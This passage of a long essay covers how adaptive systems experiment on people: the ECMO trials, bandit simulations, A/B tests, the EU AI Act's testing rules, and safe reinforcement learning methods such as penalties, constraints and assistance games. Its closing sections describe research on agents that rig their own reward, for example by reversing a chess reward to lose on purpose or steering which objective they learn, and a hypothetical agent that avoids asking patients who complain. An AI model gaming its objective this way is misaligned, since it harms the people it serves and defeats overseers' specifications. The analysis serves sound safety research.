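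Skeptics also worried about brain hemorrhages, and the Michigan team had not published the records behind its claim that at least 80% of such babies would otherwise die. Another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies had survived on a modified form of ordinary ventilation. Ware and medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals therefore began a second trial in 1986. To limit the deaths, they randomized babies equally between the two treatments until four in one group had died, then gave every later baby the other treatment.

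| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1982–84 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Harvard, randomized phase | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Harvard, second phase | 1 of 20 | no patients |
| United Kingdom, 1993–95 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

Conventional care at Harvard did surprisingly well. It saved six of ten babies, although 11 of 13 comparable babies had died there in 1982 and 1983. Ware concedes that the team had searched the old records for a subgroup with high mortality, which would have made earlier survival look worse than it was.

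The statistician Donald Berry, commenting on Ware's article, thought that the evidence for ECMO was already ample before the Harvard trial and that assigning any baby to conventional care had been unethical. He believed the Michigan babies had generally been sicker than the Harvard ones, so the high survival at Harvard did not refute the Michigan team's estimate. He may be right about this, but his argument also shows how much the case for ECMO depended on comparing groups of babies who differed in more than their treatment.

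The two American trials did not convince British doctors. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, recall that their poor quality held back the wider use of ECMO, and that people were particularly concerned about the lack of evidence on cost-effectiveness. The five British ECMO centers agreed to offer it to newborns only within a trial, so parents who wanted it had to accept an even chance of not getting it. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that the steering committee stopped recruiting early because ECMO's advantage was clear. If the babies on conventional care had died at the same rate as those sent for ECMO, about 24 more of them would have lived.

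The Michigan trial's weak evidence gave other doctors a reason to repeat the experiment, so its rule may have protected its own patients partly at the expense of later ones. But the British trial also measured disability at the age of one, which a trial of ten babies could hardly have settled under any rule. Even so, according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), the Michigan trial became a key example against adaptive designs, and researchers made little use of them for the next 20 years. One exception, a 1994 trial of fluoxetine, began with a period of ordinary randomization to ensure it had enough control patients.

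In the American trials, doctors asked parents for consent only if chance had already assigned their baby to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught families a choice they could not fully understand and might later blame themselves for. At Harvard, two review boards approved the arrangement, although it meant withholding information about the study from the parents of babies on conventional care. Ware admits that this raises difficult questions. The motive was humane, but the burden of the comparison fell on the babies on conventional care, whose parents were never asked for consent.

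### Getting the same knowledge more cheaply

In a larger trial, an adaptive rule can protect patients and still leave enough of them on the worse treatment to show that it is worse. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, tested this by simulating a real trial from 2001–2002 that compared two drugs for opioid addiction, buprenorphine-naloxone and clonidine. The original trial counted treatment as a success if the patient gave an opioid-free urine sample after 13 days. Among in-patients, 77% of those on buprenorphine-naloxone succeeded, compared with 22% of those on clonidine.

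In the simulation, an algorithm chose a drug for each of 360 patients, and the program copied the outcome of a randomly chosen real patient who had taken that drug. The algorithm received each result two weeks later, as it would have in a clinic. Averaged over 1,000 runs, equal randomization produced 154 successes and the bandit algorithms produced between 228 and 241. The algorithms gave clonidine, the less effective drug, to 14 to 38 patients, compared with 180 under equal randomization, and the difference between the drugs was still statistically significant. Most of the algorithms settled on the better drug after about 50 patients.

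The comparison overstates the algorithms' advantage a little. The real trial assigned two patients to the better drug for every one on clonidine. At that ratio, the simulated success rates would give about 185 successes, which reduces the algorithms' advantage from roughly 50% to between 23% and 30%. The difference between the drugs was also huge, and earlier studies had largely established it. Kuleshov and Precup say that this made the trial especially suitable for an adaptive method. It also raises the question of whether the doctors were in equipoise. If they weren't, the algorithms mainly reduced the harm from a comparison that was already hard to justify.

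Pawel and Held simulated several rules for assigning patients to treatments and found that the rules that moved patients most aggressively towards the apparent winner often gave less reliable conclusions. When two treatments are nearly equal, early luck can lead Thompson sampling to put more patients on the worse one than equal randomization would. Pawel and Held propose a method that allows for the possibility that the treatments don't differ. A patient receives the new treatment with a probability equal to the chance that it is better plus half the chance that there is no difference. If the new treatment has a 20% chance of being better, a 30% chance of being worse and a 50% chance of being equal, that probability is 45%. Thompson sampling ignores the possibility of no difference, so it would make the probability 40%. Designers who expect treatments to be equal therefore get more balanced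 trials, but usually fewer successes.

Using old records can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* analyzes a design for an ECMO trial that starts from the belief that conventional care saves about 20% of babies. If that is right and ECMO saves 80%, the trial typically needs only two babies in each group and has an 83% chance of finding ECMO superior. If ECMO also saves only 20%, the trial still has a 13% chance of finding it superior. The starting belief could also be badly wrong, as the Harvard team discovered when conventional care saved 60%.

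### How the cost can fall on a minority

Sometimes a system explores more on one group simply because it knows little about that group's options. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an app that directs drivers over one of two bridges. In a town of 10,000 drivers with the paper's proportions, the majority of 9,500 can reach only the north bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can reach only the south bridge and 25 can use either. The app follows an optimistic rule like UCB1, which gives a bigger bonus to whichever option it has tried less.

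When everyone uses the app, it soon has thousands of trips over the north bridge and only a few hundred over the south. By the end, UCB1's bonus would be about 0.04 for the north bridge and 0.20 for the south, so the app sends the 25 drivers in the minority south to learn more. If only the minority used the app, it would have less data on the north bridge and would send them north. The majority's data therefore helps the minority if the south bridge is faster, but makes their trips longer if the north bridge is faster.

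Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this. They made the bridges differ by 1/√T, where T is the number of users, too little to tell reliably which is better. With a standard optimistic algorithm, the minority's total regret stays below a constant if the majority's presence helps, and grows in proportion to √T if it hurts. An algorithm that always matched the better of these results would need advance information about which bridge was faster. If each bridge is equally likely to be the faster one, every algorithm's expected regret grows at least in proportion to √T, and all of it falls on the minority, because nobody in the majority has a choice.

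The theorem describes how the loss grows, but the loss in the example is tiny. With a million users, the bridges differ by only 0.001 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, so the roughly 2,500 drivers who have a choice can together lose at most about 2.5 units. The loss would matter more with drugs. If most patients can tolerate only the first of two drugs, the few who can take either become the test subjects for the second.

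The same researchers found conditions under which nobody has to explore deliberately. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for everyone. They then add a little random variation to every feature. With this variation, the algorithm can use each result to learn about options it did not choose, much as results from patients of many ages and body weights help to predict how a new patient will respond. A greedy algorithm that updates its estimates in batches does almost as well as the best possible algorithm. Its regret grows no faster than about T^(1/3), and the majority can do almost no harm to the minority.

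This is the best outcome for the people involved, since each of them gets what looks best at the time. It requires the variation to cover every feature that matters. The bridges don't meet this condition, because a trip over one reveals nothing about the other. A drug with a new ingredient doesn't meet it either, because differences among patients who have never taken the ingredient can't show what it does. The result is more promising for news recommendations, where articles and readers vary widely anyway.

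### Persuading people to explore

When someone has to explore, most people would rather someone else did it. A recommendation service cannot force its users to explore, but it has more information than any of them. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, explains how the service can use this advantage to get them to explore.

Suppose drivers believe that a main road takes either 20 or 50 minutes, with equal probability, and that a back road takes 40 minutes on average but might take only 15. The first driver takes the main road. If it takes 20 minutes and everyone hears about it, nobody will ever try the back road. But suppose only a navigation app has the first driver's time. It recommends the back road to the second driver whenever the main road took 50 minutes, and also in slightly under half the cases when it took 20. A driver who receives this advice can work out that the main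 road probably took 50 minutes and that its expected time is just over 40, so following the advice makes sense. The app can therefore get drivers to try the back road, sometimes even when its expected time is twice the main road's.

Slivkins calls it essential that the service not reveal all its information. Drivers in his model know the service's policy, so they have agreed to some extent. A patient in a randomized trial likewise accepts a procedure without knowing which treatment it will select. But a doctor in equipoise has no reason to believe either treatment is better, and so isn't hiding a better option. The service has data showing that the main road took 20 minutes. Withholding it because the driver would refuse the recommended route if told is very hard to reconcile with informed consent.

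### People who never agreed

Most people in company experiments don't know the policy either. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a company randomly shows each user one of two versions of a product and compares what users do. In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023) contrast this with universities, where a board has to review the ethics and consent procedures of experiments on people. Companies don't have to meet the same standards, and their tests rarely go through an ethics review. Polonioli and colleagues don't think every test raises a concern. For example, Google once compared shades of blue for its advertising links, and it is hard to see how that wronged anyone.

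Facebook's emotion experiment caused widespread anger. For a week in January 2012, it hid some of the positive or negative posts that 689,003 users would otherwise have seen, to find out whether this changed how they wrote. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, on average about one fewer per thousand words written. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. The journal later published an expression of concern that the study might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Users who accepted the policy when they opened an account learned nothing about this particular experiment, so they didn't give informed consent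 in the medical sense.

A more recent case involved money. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an American policy group, published a test of the grocery service Instacart in which volunteers checked the prices of the same products from the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said the tests were random and did not use personal data. Random assignment is valued in clinical trials, but here it still left some shoppers paying more than others. Instacart ended the tests later that month.

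The people at risk may not be customers at all, and the harm to them can be much worse. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because the designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

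Uber was gathering data, though the car itself was not exploring, and ordinary precautions might have saved Herzberg. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided hitting her in 17 of them. Uber could have collected much the same data at far less risk, so the risk it took fails the test of necessity, whatever one thinks about consent on public roads.

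### The reply that untested policies are experiments too

Michelle Meyer and colleagues think people often judge experiments too harshly. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019) reports 16 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. In one scenario, a hospital wanted doctors to follow safety steps and could print them either on badges or on a poster. Many participants were willing to let the hospital adopt either option for everyone without evidence, but objected to a randomized test of which saved more lives. Meyer and colleagues argue that adopting an untested policy is also an experiment on people, and a poor one because nobody learns from it.

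This is a strong point about Facebook, which already chose which posts people saw, using rules whose emotional effects nobody had measured. It is weaker for Instacart, since shoppers may accept either price for everyone and still object to paying more than the person next to them. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn also questioned how common the inconsistency is. In *Critical Condition* (2020), they found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked its worst version on its own. On that account, participants were judging what might happen to them and had no special dislike of randomizing.

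Meyer and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that companies test at all, but it also assumes that someone has reviewed both options and found them acceptable. Bird and colleagues asked whether systems that run their own experiments resist the usual remedies. There is reason to think they do, because a committee can review a badge and a poster but not every choice an algorithm will make later. Meyer and colleagues' answer therefore applies to autonomous experiments only if people vet the range of options beforehand. Even then, it doesn't cover an agent that keeps using an option after the evidence suggests it is worse.

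### Real-world testing under EU law

The European Union's AI Act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on sale, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. A company must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority, and no answer within 30 days generally counts as approval. The company must register the test, assign qualified people to oversee it, and protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A test may last six months and be extended once by another six. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. It must also report serious incidents, and it is liable for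 damage under the ordinary rules.

Participants must also give informed consent under Article 61. Before they take part, the company must explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last and any inconvenience it may cause. It must tell them how to have the system's decisions reversed, and that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason. It must record their consent and give them a copy. The police may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not negatively affect the people involved.

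The Act originally allowed this kind of testing for systems that count as high-risk because of their purpose, such as those used in hiring or education, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to cover more systems. According to the European Parliament's summary, real-world testing should also be possible for high-risk AI in a group of products with their own safety laws, including motor vehicles and aircraft. The testing changes these sources describe concern which systems companies may test, not what companies owe the participants.

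The testing rules in Articles 60 and 61 kept their original starting date of August 2, 2026, and the provisions that extend testing began to apply on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But the amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Companies can therefore run these tests well before those duties apply to the finished product.

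Few of the people described in this section would have gained much from these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ranking posts or setting grocery prices. Article 60 covers only testing before a system goes on the market, not an agent that keeps exploring on its customers after release. The Act also defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it. It isn't clear that a pedestrian crossing in front of a test car does, and no company could get signed consent from everyone on the road.

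## Writing harm to people into the objective

Designers can also choose how to handle harm to people in a system's objective, which is whatever the system tries to maximize. They can leave harm out, subtract a penalty for it from the reward, or limit how much of it the system may cause. Or they can have the system treat the written objective as incomplete evidence of what people want. The choice matters most while the system is still learning, because when it explores, it weighs what it might learn only against the harm included in its objective.

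### Leaving harm out

An agent whose reward ignores harm has no reason to avoid it, so it will cause harm whenever that is the quickest way to earn reward. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks, each with a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for breaking a safety rule. One of the training algorithms, the widely used PPO, ignored the costs.

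In one task, a robot moves between goals scattered among hazards. In a sample run, PPO drove the robot straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. An algorithm that took the hazards into account steered around most of them and still reached 31. In another task, the PPO robot spent the whole run outside its permitted area. At the highest difficulty, PPO exceeded the safety limit on all eight tasks.

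The PPO robot reached only two more goals by crossing the hazards. If the objective does not penalize harm, an agent will cause any amount of it for even the smallest gain in reward.

### Putting a price on harm

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent causes harm. Suppose the two-patient trial also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, perhaps because it requires an invasive test that later patients will not need. If the designers count a death as 10,000 failed treatments, this risk adds an expected loss of 10 successes to the 0.088 the trial already lost, for a total of 10.088. Each later patient still gains an expected 0.016 successes, so the trial's expected benefit exceeds its expected loss once there are more than 630 later patients (10.088 / 0.016 ≈ 630.5).

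With 10,000 later patients, the expected gain is 160 successes, and many people would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of a death for that. But with a million later patients, the expected gain is 16,000. Under the same objective, the agent would then run the trial even if it were certain to kill someone, which hardly anyone would accept.

In general, the trial pays when

0.016 N > 0.088 + pD,

where N is the number of later patients, p is the probability of a death and D is the penalty for it. The left side grows with every later patient and the right side doesn't, so a large enough N outweighs any fixed penalty. Designers could make the penalty grow with N, but a death would then count for more simply because more people were waiting. An infinite penalty doesn't work either. Every treatment carries some risk of death, including the old one, so all the options would score minus infinity and the agent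 could not choose between them.

Discounting caps the gain by giving each patient's result γ times the weight of the previous patient's, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. However many patients follow, together they count for at most 1/(1 − γ) patients.

| Discount factor γ | Most that all later patients can count for | Largest possible gain from the trial | Can the trial pay? | Weight of a death 1,000 patients from now |
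|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 patients | 1.6 successes | No | 0.4 failures |
| 0.998 | 500 patients | 8 successes | No | 1,350 failures |
| 0.999 | 1,000 patients | 16 successes | Yes | 3,680 failures |

Whether the agent risks a death can therefore depend on the third decimal place of the discount factor, which designers often choose for mathematical convenience. Discounting also gives less weight to later harms, as it does to later benefits. With a factor of 0.99, a death 1,000 patients from now counts for less than half as much as one failed treatment today, so a treatment whose dangers appear late would look almost harmless.

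In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise two other objections to fixed penalties. First, designers cannot tell beforehand which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the agent safe while it is learning.

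The results in *CRAX* fit the first objection. One algorithm, which subtracted the costs from the reward, ended within the safety limit on 88% of the tasks at the lowest difficulty, but only 38% at the middle level and 25% at the highest. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that when safety is weighed against other objectives as one of them, the weights determine whether the learned policy is safe.

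*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns rules of behavior from a teacher's examples. The designer then sets a weight between 0, where the agent follows only the learned rules, and 1, where it follows only the reward. In the paper's example, a doctor doesn't want a system to recommend a drug that usually works, because it lowers patients' quality of life. At settings between 0 and 1, a large enough expected reward can override the doctor's objection.

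### Setting a limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the idea to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At each step t, the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The probability of each possible next state depends only on that state and action. The agent receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and, separately, incurs a cost c(sₜ, aₜ). It looks for the policy that maximizes

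E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen and d is the limit. A process can have several costs, each with its own limit.

This removes the long-horizon problem in the drug trial. If the cost counts deaths and the limit is 0.0005 deaths per trial, the agent is not allowed to run a trial with a 0.001 chance of a death, whether ten people or ten million are waiting for the drug.

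Ray and colleagues favor limits partly because they separate what a system should do from what it should not do. A reward for assembling one product is little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs. They also argue that once a hazard is below some level, reducing it further usually doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. That is reasonable for a motor's temperature, but much less convincing when the limit is on the number of people injured, because each injury avoided is a real improvement even below the limit.

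The limit applies to each episode, so the total harm it permits grows with the number of episodes. A limit of 0.01 harms per episode permits 10,000 harms over a million episodes. The benefits also grow with the scale of deployment, but an operator who wants to limit total harm has to lower the per-episode limit as the number of episodes rises.

An average can also hide how the harm is distributed. Vignola and colleagues note that a limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee that any particular run stays below it. In the highest-cost navigation runs in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), the agent broke the rules for much of the run. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui compare seven ways of writing a limit. The table shows three basic ones, restated for harm to people.

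| Type of limit | Condition in each episode | What it permits in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected harm | Expected number of harms ≤ 0.01 | An average of 10,000 harms, spread out or concentrated in a few episodes |
| Limit on the probability of harm | Probability of at least one harm ≤ 0.01 | An average of 10,000 harmful episodes, with any number of people hurt in each |
| Limit that the agent may never break | Probability of any harm = 0 | No harm |

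The probability of at least one harm cannot exceed the expected number of harms. A policy that keeps the expected number below a given limit therefore also keeps the probability below that limit, but the reverse is not true. Under a limit on probability, a bus crash that injures fifty passengers counts the same as one that injures a single passenger.

A limit that the agent may never break gives the most protection, but few useful actions carry no risk, so designers usually apply such limits to something they can measure and control. Kushwaha and colleagues list the force in a robot's joints, the distance between a car and other road users, and the dose of a drug. These limits help only as far as the measured quantity tracks the harm. For example, a car that always keeps the required distance can still hit someone who steps out from behind a van. Kushwaha and colleagues also mention that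 designers can represent an absolute limit as a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty, which in practice means the agent again weighs harm against reward.

### How the Lagrangian method works

A limit states what the agent must achieve but not how to achieve it. The most common approach is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price and adjusts the price during training. It combines reward and cost into one quantity,

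L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where J(π) is the expected reward of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected cost. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm measures the average cost.
2. The algorithm changes λ by α (J_c(π) − d), where α is a step size, but never lets it fall below zero.
3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that remains after subtracting λ times the cost.

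The penalty weight rises when the measured harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a crowded square, which earns a reward of 10 and injures someone in 3% of deliveries, or go around it, which earns 9 and injures nobody. The limit is 0.01 injuries per delivery. The penalty weight starts at zero, the step size is 100, and the algorithm updates the weight after every 1,000 deliveries. For simplicity, the robot always takes the route that is better at the current weight.

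When the penalty per injury, λ, is zero, the robot crosses the square. Its injury rate is 0.02 above the limit, so λ rises by 100 × 0.02 = 2 after each batch. Going around becomes the better choice only when 0.03λ exceeds 1, which requires λ to exceed 33.3. That takes 17 batches, during which the robot injures an expected 510 people, compared with the 170 the limit would have allowed.

The robot then goes around the square and injures nobody. This is 0.01 below the limit, so the penalty for injuries falls by 1 per batch. When the penalty reaches 33, the robot returns to the square. From then on it crosses the square in one batch out of every three. Its long-run average is exactly 0.01 injuries per delivery, but its policy exceeds the limit whenever it crosses the square.

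A larger step size would shorten the first stage, but the robot would still have to injure people before the penalty rose from zero, because the algorithm responds only to harm it has measured. Starting with a high penalty only postpones the injuries. If the penalty started at 100, it would fall to 33 over 67 harmless batches, and the robot would then enter the square.

The limit itself partly causes the repeated returns. Under a budget of 0.01, the robot's best policy is to cross the square a third of the time, because the objective does not reward staying below the limit. Tomilin and colleagues similarly call some of their policies overly conservative because they leave part of the safety budget unused. That criticism makes sense for a simulated robot, but it would be strange to criticize a real one for injuring fewer people than its budget allowed.

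### Violations during training

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to measure how agents behave while they learn under such limits. OpenAI wanted algorithms that are safe during learning, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any. In each of its 18 tasks with safety costs, a simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box, and incurs a cost when it enters a danger zone or touches something forbidden, such as a vase or a moving object. Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

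Ray and colleagues tested Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms. By the end of training, both met the limit more or less reliably, but they earned only 24% and 33% of the reward that PPO earned without a limit. With a four-legged robot, one of them earned no reward on average. Over all of training, both still incurred costs at about a quarter of PPO's rate. Another algorithm, designed to respect limits throughout training, failed to meet them on nearly all the tasks. The researchers concluded that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them."

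Later tests found the same difficulty. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), conventional methods repeatedly exceeded the limit on two Safety Gym tasks, especially early in training but also after their policies had settled. A stricter method was much safer, but it still exceeded the limit in some episodes and earned far less reward. The experiments in *GUARD* (2023) set the limit to zero, and conventional methods rarely avoided violations altogether.

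Tomilin and colleagues made a more recent measurement, taking some of their tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, and again setting the cost limit at 25 per episode. For four of the algorithms with limits, they recorded how far the cost exceeded the limit over 500 million training steps. In a task where a humanoid robot must keep below a set speed, all four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than 25 on average. In two navigation tasks, all four noticeably exceeded the limit, because an agent has to discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them.

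On two of the tasks, none of the four methods ever exceeded the limit, but the limit was so loose there that even PPO finished within it. A refined Lagrangian method, designed to keep the penalty weight from overshooting, broke the limit less than the basic version on every task where either broke it. The basic version finished within the limit on every task at the two higher difficulty levels, but it earned little reward.

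These violations hurt nobody because they happened in simulation. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world as agents took on work involving people, who are hard to simulate. A method acceptable in a simulator could then injure hundreds of people before it learned to stay within its limit.

The type of limit affects what researchers can guarantee. Wachi and colleagues list 17 works on agents that learn by acting under a limit on expected cost, and only one guarantees safety during training. Seven of the eight works they list on limits that the agent may never break do so. Such guarantees again depend on prior knowledge. Li and colleagues note that, for a limit on expected cost, this knowledge is commonly a policy already known to be safe.

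### The written objective as evidence

Another weakness of limits is that whoever writes the cost function can forget something. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that limits therefore only move the problem of specifying the right objective from the reward to the cost function. They reply that designers can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards, and that a learned rule about harm may carry over better between tasks.

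Another response is for the agent to assume that its objective is incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on test maps of dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which she never thought about. A robot that takes the reward literally might drive straight into it.

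Their method treats the written reward as a clue to what Alice wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the situations they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ]).

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote for the kinds of terrain, and w* is the set that reflects what she really wants, which she knows only implicitly, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes. The vector φ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses in the tests when it follows the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to infer the probability of each possible w*. Since there was no lava in the tests, its entry in φ is zero and its true weight drops out of the formula, so the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the reward.

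This uncertainty alone would not protect the robot, because maximizing expected reward means using the average weight for lava, which might carry no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of plausible weights and judge each square of the map by the worst of them. Some of these weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

They tested this on maps that were 5% lava. When the robot could directly sense the terrain type, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it received only raw sensor readings and had no built-in way to recognize lava, but it still usually stayed away. It did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward applied to the labels. The robot then had to work out which weights on the raw readings would produce the same behavior, and how uncertain those weights were.

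This caution has the opposite effect on people around an exploring agent from an optimistic rule such as UCB1, because it gives unfamiliar things the lowest score instead of a bonus. A delivery robot that Alice had tested only in an empty warehouse would avoid pedestrians as it avoids lava.

The method guards only against situations that didn't arise in the tests. If the robot had bumped into people during testing, the formula would count the written reward as evidence that Alice didn't mind much, even if she had overlooked the collisions.

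Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution also makes their robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. In medicine, the equivalent might be a new treatment that works. The researchers expected that the robot could solve this problem by asking its designer more questions, which would let it find out whether an unfamiliar thing is good or bad without trying it.

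### Assistance games

Assistance games make asking such questions part of the agent's task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. Both know the prior probability of each value of θ, but only the person knows its actual value. Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the objective includes neither.

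Suppose a robot is choosing a ten-day course of treatment for a patient. A strong drug is worth 10 to a patient who doesn't mind its side effects and −10 to one who does. A mild drug is worth 4 to either. If the robot assigns equal probability to each kind of patient, the strong drug has an expected value of 0, so the mild drug is the better choice. Asking the patient subtracts 1 for the time and trouble, but it lets the robot always choose correctly. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 6, which is higher than the mild drug's 4, so the robot asks.

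Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the patient doesn't mind the side effects. Giving the strong drug immediately is worth 9, and asking first is worth 8.7. The robot seeks information only when doing so raises the expected value, so it no longer asks, and one patient in twenty gets a drug that makes them miserable.

According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on assistance games used around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while its own method handles about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents algorithms for people and assistants who interact repeatedly, and bounds their regret relative to a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have achieved. These results make the approach more practical, but an algorithm with low regret can still seriously harm a few people.

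The robot also serves only the people in the game, so with a single player, an injury to a passerby matters only as much as that player cares about it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that serve several people with different interests by maximizing the sum of their rewards. Rawls's objection to setting one person's gain against another's loss applies again here. Maximizing the sum also gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences so that the robot will favor them. The paper examines how much this incentive weakens when people have to show their preferences through choices that require them to give something up.

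### Learning preferences by acting on people

The robot could also find out what the undecided patient wants by giving them the strong drug for one day and watching what happens. If the patient doesn't mind the side effects, the robot continues and the full course is worth 10. If the patient does mind, that day is worth −1 and nine days on the mild drug are worth 3.6, for a total of 2.6. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 6.3, which is more than the 6 from asking, so the robot would test the drug on the patient instead of asking.

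A defender of assistance games can reply that patients generally hate this kind of treatment. If θ includes a strong dislike of unannounced experiments, the shared reward already penalizes such experiments. This reply is good if the robot's starting beliefs give enough weight to that dislike. Otherwise, the robot may learn how much patients resent the experiments only by running them.

Experiments on preferences are also easy to misread. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasizes that what a robot should infer from one action depends on the person's whole policy. The robot learns something from "I'm fine" if a patient says it only when it is true, but nothing if the patient always says it out of politeness or fear.

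### Influencing what the agent learns

An agent may also influence which objective it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn an objective while pursuing it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The banker's objective is easier to satisfy and brings a reward of 10, while the doctor's brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can select its own objective by deciding which parent to ask.

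Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which objective it should expect to learn. They call it uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot affect.

They tested the example on a small grid containing the parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent had this information. It avoided asking them because, until it asked, the rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. It took the money and calculated its reward as 4.9, although its reward under the correct objective was −0.1.

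In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walked to the mother for an answer it already knew, then went back for the money. This earned 9.5 under the banker's objective, while going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. The detour was worse under the doctor's objective too, but the agent needed the mother's answer to be scored on the banker's objective. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if its objectives are suitably relabeled.

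Preventing an agent from shifting the odds is not enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns points for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns points when its opponent wins. Each objective still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

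An agent that experiments on patients would have a similar incentive. Suppose it learns how heavily to count a side effect from what patients tell it. The less they seem to mind, the less its objective penalizes its experiments. It could therefore ask only the patients who rarely complain, or avoid the subject. This requires only an objective that depends on answers the agent can influence, not a dislike of patients or a plan to deceive anyone.

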